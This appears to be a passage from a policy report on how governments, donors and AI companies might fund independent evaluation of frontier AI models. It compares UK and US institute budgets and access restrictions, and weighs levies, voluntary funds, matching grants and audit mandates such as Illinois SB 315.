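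The large country could pay the small one to improve its testing. If it covered the small country's extra costs as well as its own, it would want to raise the minimum from 10 to 30, which would cost it another $40m and bring it about $65.9m in benefits. The medium country would pay for its own increase, since it already wants a minimum of 30. So under the weakest-link rule, a rich state can have a selfish reason to fund testing abroad, although the small country might then stop paying its own $10m.

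### What governments pay

The British government's June 2025 spending plans gave AISI £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came out of £2bn for AI, which Highways Magazine reports covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share averages £60m a year. Mint puts the annual budget at about £66m, which is compatible with that average if spending varies from year to year.

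HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m in October 2026 but gave no period for the money. If the government spreads it over three years, AISI will get an extra £40m a year.

The £360m total that the New York Times reported, in the article carried by The Indian Express, is more likely to cover everything since the institute began in November 2023 than to combine the old £240m with the new £120m. Those two amounts also add up to £360m, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the Times published its figure in May, five months before the October announcement. If the figure does cover everything since the institute began, about £120m of it was for the period before April 2026, or roughly £50m a year, and the total promised is now £480m.

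CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the whole October package at about £600m, so AISI's share was a fifth. The largest item was a biosecurity initiative that includes a new laboratory for detecting outbreaks and speeding up the development of treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200m to the laboratory, mostly in credits and access to models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Neither the biosecurity funding nor the companies' contributions should count as spending on tests of AI models.

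CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100m. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet be sure what the agency would need.

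At October's exchange rate, £60m is about $80m. This fits the estimate in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the American budget is about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a lower ratio, almost six to one, and adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff. To match the share of its economy that Britain spends, the United States would have to spend around $640m a year, far more than even Obernolte's $100m.

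Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. The EU AI Office is hard to compare with them because it also enforces the EU's AI law.

### Why Britain outspends the United States

British ministers have been fairly open about what they hope to gain from funding AI evaluation, and the first benefit is security. According to Futurescot, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in April 2026 that testing had shown Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. A government that learns this early can warn its hospitals and banks before criminals have a model with similar abilities.

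The UK government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in early 2025. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website announced at the same time that a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including threats to British citizens. The joint-product model would predict this kind of change, because the change directs more of the institute's work to problems that matter to the country paying for it.

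Evaluation also gives a state international influence. AISI contributes to international standards through the OECD, the G7 and other bodies, and a country has more to offer them if it has tested the models itself. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain's strategy as an attempt to stay relevant as an "honest broker" although it lags behind the United States and China in building advanced models. The Treasury also claims that better protection against AI risks will make investors more confident about building in Britain.

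These are claims by people defending a budget, and nobody has put a value on the benefits. They still help explain why a country without a leading developer might pay more. The US government can call the companies, pass laws that bind them or block their exports. Britain has less power over them, so it has more need to offer them something useful. In return for access, AISI's testers find weaknesses that the companies can fix, and companies have credited them for this in several system cards.

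The United States may also pay less for access to models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

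American officials could reasonably expect the laboratories, most of which are in the United States, to do much of the remaining work. In September President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and their internal testing is probably much larger than either government's. But internal testing is a poor substitute for government testing if the purpose is to check a company's claims about its own model. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps partly because it would prefer taxpayers to pay.

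CAISI's budget also leaves out whatever the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies spend. Staff from other agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and their own agencies presumably pay them. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which suggests that more of the work may move to agencies that don't publish their budgets. Hidden spending of $70m a year would be enough to match AISI, and that is a small amount for American intelligence. AISI's budget doesn't include everything Britain spends either, since the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review one of AISI's test networks.

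Secrecy can't explain how the administration has treated CAISI, nor does the administration seem to have been calculating how much testing it could leave to its allies. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. By November it still had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its funding was still $10m.

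Another possible explanation, from the best-shot example, is that Britain started early and the United States saw no need to duplicate its methods. This may be true of software such as Inspect, but it is a weak explanation for the whole gap. A larger country would leave the work to a smaller one only if it valued the work no more than 2.7 times as much, and by size alone the United States should value evaluation about eight times as much as Britain does. For the explanation to hold, American officials would have to value evaluation much less than the size of their economy suggests.

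The private benefits probably explain much of the British budget, and domestic politics probably explains much of the American one. We can't infer from the budgets whether either country responds to the other. CAISI's funding stayed at $10m for three years, so there is no American cut to compare with British spending.

### How the host country can keep others out

An unreleased model was already a club good, and its developer alone decided who had access. The events of 2026 showed that the developer's government can also block access.

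Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

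Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and had this policy for every new frontier model.

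That would make the request a delay rather than a refusal, and AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But when a company releases a model within days or weeks, a delay can be as bad as a refusal, because AISI would have to test a model that attackers could already use.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. His statement is only partly reassuring because he didn't list all the models, and Google wasn't one of the two companies named in the reports about the American request. He also said of Britain's position, according to The Indian Express, that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

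The American government's request is hard to explain as free riding. A country that wanted others to pay for its safety would want British experts to test American models as early as possible. The American government seems to have cared more about being first to know of any weaknesses, a private benefit that early access for AISI would reduce. The request also leaves everyone else worse off, since AISI publishes many of its findings and CAISI has stopped doing so.

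Exclusion could also affect what Britain is willing to spend. Suppose testing is worth 50 ln q to Britain in private benefits when it is certain of early access, and 10 ln q without it for the general knowledge it produces, where q is British spending in millions of pounds. If s is the chance of getting access, Britain spends

q = 50 × s + 10

With certain access it spends £60m. If the chance falls to a half, it spends £35m.

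A month after the request became public, the British government announced the extra £120m. It may have decided earlier, expected access to continue, or thought a stronger institute would be harder to leave out. AISI can also do useful work without anybody's permission. In the 2025 ministerial statement, the government promised to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and no government can withhold an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

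### What countries miss when they rely on others' tests

Most countries have no institute of AISI's size. They may learn little from AISI's published results about how a model behaves in their own languages, or about the crimes their citizens are likely to face.

The institutes have tried to share some of this work through an international network with ten members. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the network's three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025, and also looked at twelve African evaluation projects. They distinguish design authority, which is deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

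In each joint test, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Singapore led the second, which covered ten languages. It ran all the language tests on its own platform and wrote the marking guide, while Kenya, the network's only African member, marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, which tested AI agents, Kenya also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But according to the reports, the exercise's leaders ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools.

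The automatic graders in the third exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India wasn't a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the graders. The people best able to notice grading errors in these languages therefore had little chance to correct the software. Adan and colleagues say their records don't prove that this lack of influence made the graders less reliable.

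Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada is a rich country, and it also has no documented record of running models in any of the exercises. The published reports don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to. Useful tests also don't always need expensive machines. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processing time on advanced chips for one of its speech recognition studies, and a study of African fetal ultrasound scans, led from Barcelona, ran on a single consumer graphics card.

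All twelve African projects relied on temporary resources, and none combined dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate for several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no computers of its own appear in public records. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing credits. When such credits run out, a team may be unable to repeat its test on next year's model, which could easily behave differently.

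None of the projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision. Some also had to adapt questions from English. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but when a model does badly on a translated question, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the translation caused the error.

The study covers only twelve projects, too few for statistics, and relies on public documents, which may leave out informal arrangements. It also counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so it isn't surprising that projects controlling their own infrastructure came out as more independent. The researchers acknowledge this overlap. Still, no project that controlled only the design reached more than partial independence.

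In the weakest-link example, the large country gained by paying for better testing in the small one. The same argument applies to testing in Kiswahili if attackers elsewhere could also use the language to get around a model's safeguards. It applies less well to testing for a scam that works only on Kenyan mobile phones, because Kenyans would bear most of the losses and a foreign government would have little selfish reason to pay.

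Adan and colleagues want members of joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They also want governments to fund permanent institutions in Africa for several years at a time. The money needn't be a serious obstacle for a rich country, but direct access may be, since the US government has asked companies to make even British testers wait. For now, an institute in Nairobi could most easily run its own tests on open-weight models, provided it had the computers.

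## Levies, mandates, pooled funds and grants compared

An institute in Nairobi could buy its computers with a donor's grant, taxes, or a charge on the companies whose models it tests. The choice affects the size of its budget and determines who picks the evaluators and which tests they run.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What it produces | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
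| General taxation | Taxpayers | The government | Public institutes and shared tools | The public's failure to pay for what it gains | Budgets that change with politics |
| Philanthropic grants | Donors | The donor | Tests that companies and governments neglect | Gaps that nobody has a commercial reason to fill | No guarantee of renewal |
| Voluntary industry pool | Companies that join | The fund | Assessments and shared research | An evaluator's dependence on one client | Free riding by companies that stay out |
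| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | A fund administrator | Assessments and shared methods | Free riding, and the client's choice of assessor | Pressure on the administrator |
| Direct payment under a legal mandate | Each company, for its own audit | Usually the company | A report on that company | Companies' freedom to skip the audit | Issuer-pays |
| Members' association | Members, through their dues | The association | Inspections of members' own equipment | The cost of separate inspectors for each member | Dangers to outsiders, and companies that don't join |

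### Where a subsidy buys most

Taxes suit shared evaluation because the outside public gets 60% of the benefit in the running example and would otherwise pay nothing. A government can also pay for tests that no customer requests. But the power to tax doesn't guarantee adequate funding. The American budget stayed at $10m for three years while models improved enormously. Donors can act faster than governments and can pay for work that embarrasses both companies and governments, but nobody can require them to keep giving.

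Either kind of funder can give a lump sum or match what a company spends. In the running example, a lump sum of $40m for tests with no private benefit would only replace laboratory A's own money. A matching grant instead lowers the price of each test. If the government pays half of every bill, a laboratory keeps buying until another dollar of testing is worth only 50 cents to it. With the benefits assumed in the example, that doubles total spending.

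| $m a year | Tests with private benefits | Tests without |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending before the match | 92.3 | 40 |
| Total spending after it | 184.6 | 80 |
| Cost to the government | 92.3 | 40 |
| Net gain to everyone | 87.9 | 98.6 |
| Net gain per dollar of subsidy | $0.95 | $2.47 |

The net gain is the value of the extra testing minus its full cost. For the tests without private benefits, doubling the amount of testing is worth 200 × ln 2, or $138.6m, and costs another $40m. A dollar of subsidy therefore does more than twice as much good for the tests with the least private benefit, because the laboratories had left more valuable work undone there.

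Matching grants don't work for a test that no laboratory wants even at half price, so the government has to pay for all of it. A company could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety evaluation to claim the money, so someone would have to check the bills.

### The boiler inspectors

Businesses sometimes set up inspections without waiting for a subsidy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several. A qualified technician could have found the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now check cars and medical devices.

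The owners had good private reasons to join, since an explosion could destroy a brewery as well as kill its workers. Combining inspection with insurance also gave the association a reason to be strict. Suppose an explosion would cost it 100,000 marks, and an inspector thinks a boiler has a 5% chance of exploding that year. Passing the boiler would cost the association an expected 5,000 marks, probably far more than the owner pays in dues. An assessor who doesn't insure the client loses money by being lenient only if somebody finds out.

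AI developers would find this hard to copy. There are few of them, their models may share the same weakness, and a serious accident could hurt people on several continents. If five developers insured one another, a $1bn accident would cost each of them $200m. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will one day offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, but they acknowledge that global risks are harder to insure than car crashes. They want clearer liability laws first, so that developers know what damage they would have to pay for.

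### A fund worth 0.05% of capital spending

For the nearer future, Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Leading AI companies would pay into it, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on a contract from the company it was examining. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by enlarging its AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could add to it.

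Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers data centres and other long-lived assets. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to about $10m to $50m, based on capital spending of $19bn to $100bn at the top companies. These amounts are per company (0.05% of $19bn is $9.5m, and 0.05% of $100bn is $50m), so the whole fund would be several times larger.

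Spending has also grown since Koivula and Tlaie wrote. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' plans were up 77% from $410bn the year before. At 0.05%, they would together owe about $363m, up from $205m on the previous year's spending. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220bn, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), which would make its share $110m. Koivula and Tlaie had defended their range as similar to the average audit fees of large American companies, but $110m is more than twice the top of that range.

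These are upper estimates, because the four companies also spend capital on things unrelated to general-purpose AI, such as warehouses. If half of the total counted, they would owe about $181m, still more than twice AISI's average budget. That money might be hard to spend well, because there are few qualified evaluators to hire.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they could owe little while the data centres' owners paid instead. Counting rent as well would reduce this problem. The fund's income would also depend on how much companies build. If they halved construction in a bad year, that income would halve too, although the models already on sale would still need testing.

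Because the scheme is voluntary, each company must also find it worth joining. In the pure public good version of the running example, equal payments of $26.7m would fund the laboratories' joint optimum, but B and C would each pay more than the extra evaluation was worth to them, so both would do better to stay out. A flat percentage of capital spending could easily put some companies in a similar position, though some might pay anyway to look responsible.

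Companies that do join can still leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people may post on the company's platforms, offers a partial remedy. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130m, intended to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss them. But the trust still depends on Meta to add money from time to time.

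Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation should make it harder for an assessor to grow too close to a client. But it could be disruptive in AI, because an evaluator needs time to learn a laboratory's internal systems and only one or two others may be able to take over. Under their proposal, assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

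### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that would make companies pay fees in advance. The fees would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a company has and how hard they are to assess, with a sliding scale for different firms. This avoids tying evaluation budgets to data-centre construction. The proposal gives no rate or total, so nobody can yet tell how expensive it would be.

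Their assessors are independent verification organisations, or IVOs, a term that American lawmakers use for approved outside evaluators of AI. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualified. A fund administrator inside that body would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would have its own governors, and AI companies and IVOs would have no role in governing it.

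IVOs would bid for work by submitting evaluation plans. An allocation committee would check each plan's technical quality and security before comparing prices, and could rotate assignments among qualified bidders. A company could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but couldn't choose a more lenient one. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of work without needing to see the findings, and assessors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

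The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Assessments of particular AI systems |
| Protected reserve | Repeated tests and responses to incidents, with no veto for companies or the original assessor |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' skills and better access to information |
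| Public reporting | Collecting and publishing combined findings |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits and performance reviews |

The third account pays most directly for shared infrastructure, but Kalkar and colleagues don't suggest what share of the money it should get. In the running example, a $30m levy would have the same effect on total evaluation as the state grant, but the laboratories would pay for it. The levy would add about $21m to the total if all of it were spent on shared work, nothing if it only replaced the laboratories' own tests, and about $10m if the administrator split it evenly between the two.

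Replacing a laboratory's own tests with the fund's could still be worthwhile, because outsiders may trust the fund's tests more. The administrator could also choose tests that companies neglect. But if a legislature wanted both more evaluation and more trustworthy evaluation, it would have to protect the third account from demands to spend everything on the first.

The proposal would also stretch the money across more kinds of work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the same model may need independent evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. They also want companies that adopt AI to contribute eventually. This seems fair if those companies create some of the risk, but a fund meant for a few laboratories could then have to assess thousands of products. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, which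 might gain from such a fund.

### What the precedents support

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several older arrangements, including the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Since the Act, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trial results. A company has a strong reason to pay, because it can't sell a new drug without approval. Besides the fee, the company still arranges and pays for the trials itself.

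The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American non-profit, inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. Congress created its funding system in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, and amended it in 2010. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay "accounting support fees", and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The levy pays for checking those auditors, which is a much smaller job than doing all the audits.

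The US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. This arrangement is a good model for studying questions that matter to a whole industry, such as whether a new kind of test predicts real accidents. The institute doesn't decide whether a particular car may go on sale.

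These examples support parts of the plan, but none is a compulsory fund that hires private assessors to examine individual products. The factory trial in Gujarat, with its central pool and assigned auditors, came closer. A government could start with a levy for checking evaluators and developing shared tests, where the precedents are strongest, and let companies keep paying for their own assessments. That would cost less, but it would not solve the problem of companies choosing their own assessors.

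### When a test becomes the price of entry

A legal mandate can make a company pay for a test without anyone collecting money first. Laboratory C in the running example refused to pay for a $2m safety test because most of the benefit would go to its competitors. If the law required C to pass that test before selling a model that would earn it $20m, C would pay for it. The benefit to everyone else would be unchanged, but the law would have made the test part of C's own cost of reaching customers.

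C would also look for the cheapest way to meet the requirement. If a $100,000 questionnaire satisfied the law, C would have no reason to buy the $2m test. A mandate can therefore make companies buy something without ensuring that it's useful.

Mandates may pay for some infrastructure indirectly. Suppose a testbed costs $10m to build, and an auditor can charge each client $3m more than it costs to run the test. Four clients would repay the investment, so an auditor that expected steady demand might build the testbed without a grant. It would then have a commercial reason to stop other auditors from using it, and each of them might build its own. A public testbed could prevent much of that duplication.

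Illinois became the first American state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028.

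The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, so it is still an issuer-pays model. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to work on site and may restrict its note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

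The audit mainly examines compliance. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set its own thresholds, and it doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could therefore find that a company had complied with a weak policy.

The word "mandate" also overstates the consequences of skipping an audit. Before a large developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois, it must have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee, but it doesn't need an audit. Failing to have one carries a civil penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for a later one. If an audit cost $5m, even the largest first penalty would cost less, although a company might still comply to avoid bad publicity or further violations.

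### Demand and money under current rules

In the autumn of 2026, other American and European rules differed in whether they created customers for evaluators and whether they raised money for evaluation.

| Measure | Status | Does it create demand? | Does it provide money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, for compliance audits | Fees cover only the state's administration |
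| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Little, mainly through possible use in court | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with auditors registering by 2029 | No | No evaluation fund |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, with a voluntary pilot | Some, through help in civil cases | No evaluation fund reported |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | Yes, for model evaluations | No |
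| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes if passed, twice a year | No evaluation fund reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement signed in September 2026 | Some, if companies keep their promises | No |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law doesn't require AI companies to hire an IVO. A company that hires one can pay market rates, and a court hearing a claim about harm from the company's AI can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

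An earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a stronger incentive. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, unless the other side proved otherwise. If a developer expected to pay $200m in damages and the presumption would cut that by a tenth, certification would be worth $20m to it. The enacted wording gives a less certain advantage, so companies will probably pay less for certification. But the presumption would have been dangerous if lenient assessors could grant it.

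AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The register may help buyers find a suitable auditor but doesn't require anyone to look for one. An earlier draft on LegiPlex would have required auditors to pay an enrolment fee.

Connecticut's pilot may appeal more to companies. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its standards, and that companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The value of this support will depend on how courts treat it. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect to fail can choose not to take part.

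The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories. They must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires independent assessments only in specified situations, so it doesn't require an outside test of every model. Unlike Illinois, the code creates demand for tests of the models themselves. But it doesn't provide the money a small evaluator may need for staff and testbeds long before its first client pays.

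The FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers in the United States to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also call for CAISI to develop evaluation standards. If CAISI's budget stayed at $10m, the bill could give the agency more work without the money to do it.

A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require assessments just as often but would override some state laws. Illinois's law lets developers comply by meeting federal requirements instead, if those are at least substantially equivalent. An auditor thinking of building a testbed for the Illinois market has to consider that the rules may change before the first audit.

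The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is much weaker because it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues fear that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification. The accord could still bring evaluators some work before 2028, on terms that the companies choose.

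### Objections to making companies pay

Opponents of a compulsory fund can point out that the industry might capture it. Companies that can no longer choose their assessors could lobby the officials who do, or help write rules that are easy to satisfy. Kalkar and colleagues say Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. They think such narrow definitions of risk draw attention away from more common harms.

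Many evaluators come from the same professional circles as laboratory staff, so a central fund might assign work to people who think like the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between laboratories and evaluators. These rules would help with conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

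Governments can capture a fund too. CAISI's recent history shows how an administration can change an evaluator's leadership and stop it from publishing. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental oversight body might be better protected from political changes and government salary caps. It would still need public approval of its budget, so someone in government could use the budget to punish unwelcome findings. General taxation has the same weakness, but philanthropic grants mostly avoid it.

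Audits can also protect large companies from new competitors. A $5m audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer with $500m but only 0.01% for one with $50bn. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller developers, though they still have to report serious safety incidents. A small company can therefore release a dangerous model without an audit. That risk may be acceptable while frontier models are so expensive to train that few small companies build them.

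Rules for evaluators can also create barriers. A specialist team of four probably can't afford a compliance department the way a large consultancy can. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small IVO use written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead, and would let several small groups bid together. The grants for new entrants in their third account should also help, as long as established evaluators don't decide who gets them.

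Voluntary pools especially raise antitrust concerns because competitors who meet to divide the cost of safety assessments could also agree to delay products or avoid expensive safeguards. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit that involves civil society representatives would help address this. A levy avoids more of the problem because the companies don't have to agree on how much to pay or whom to hire.

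The most persuasive objection is that companies will do the minimum. Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". Well-designed standards can't fully prevent this, because models change faster than lawmakers can revise a checklist. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. They also want the oversight body to inspect a sample of completed assessments.

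Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. In the earlier example of an assessor tempted to go easy on a client, honesty became the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeded 20%. The chance would exceed that threshold if inspectors repeated a randomly chosen quarter of all assessments and reliably caught leniency. A modest levy could pay for these checks even if companies kept hiring their own assessors. Illinois will give state officials redacted copies of the audit reports, but its law doesn't assign anyone to repeat the audits.
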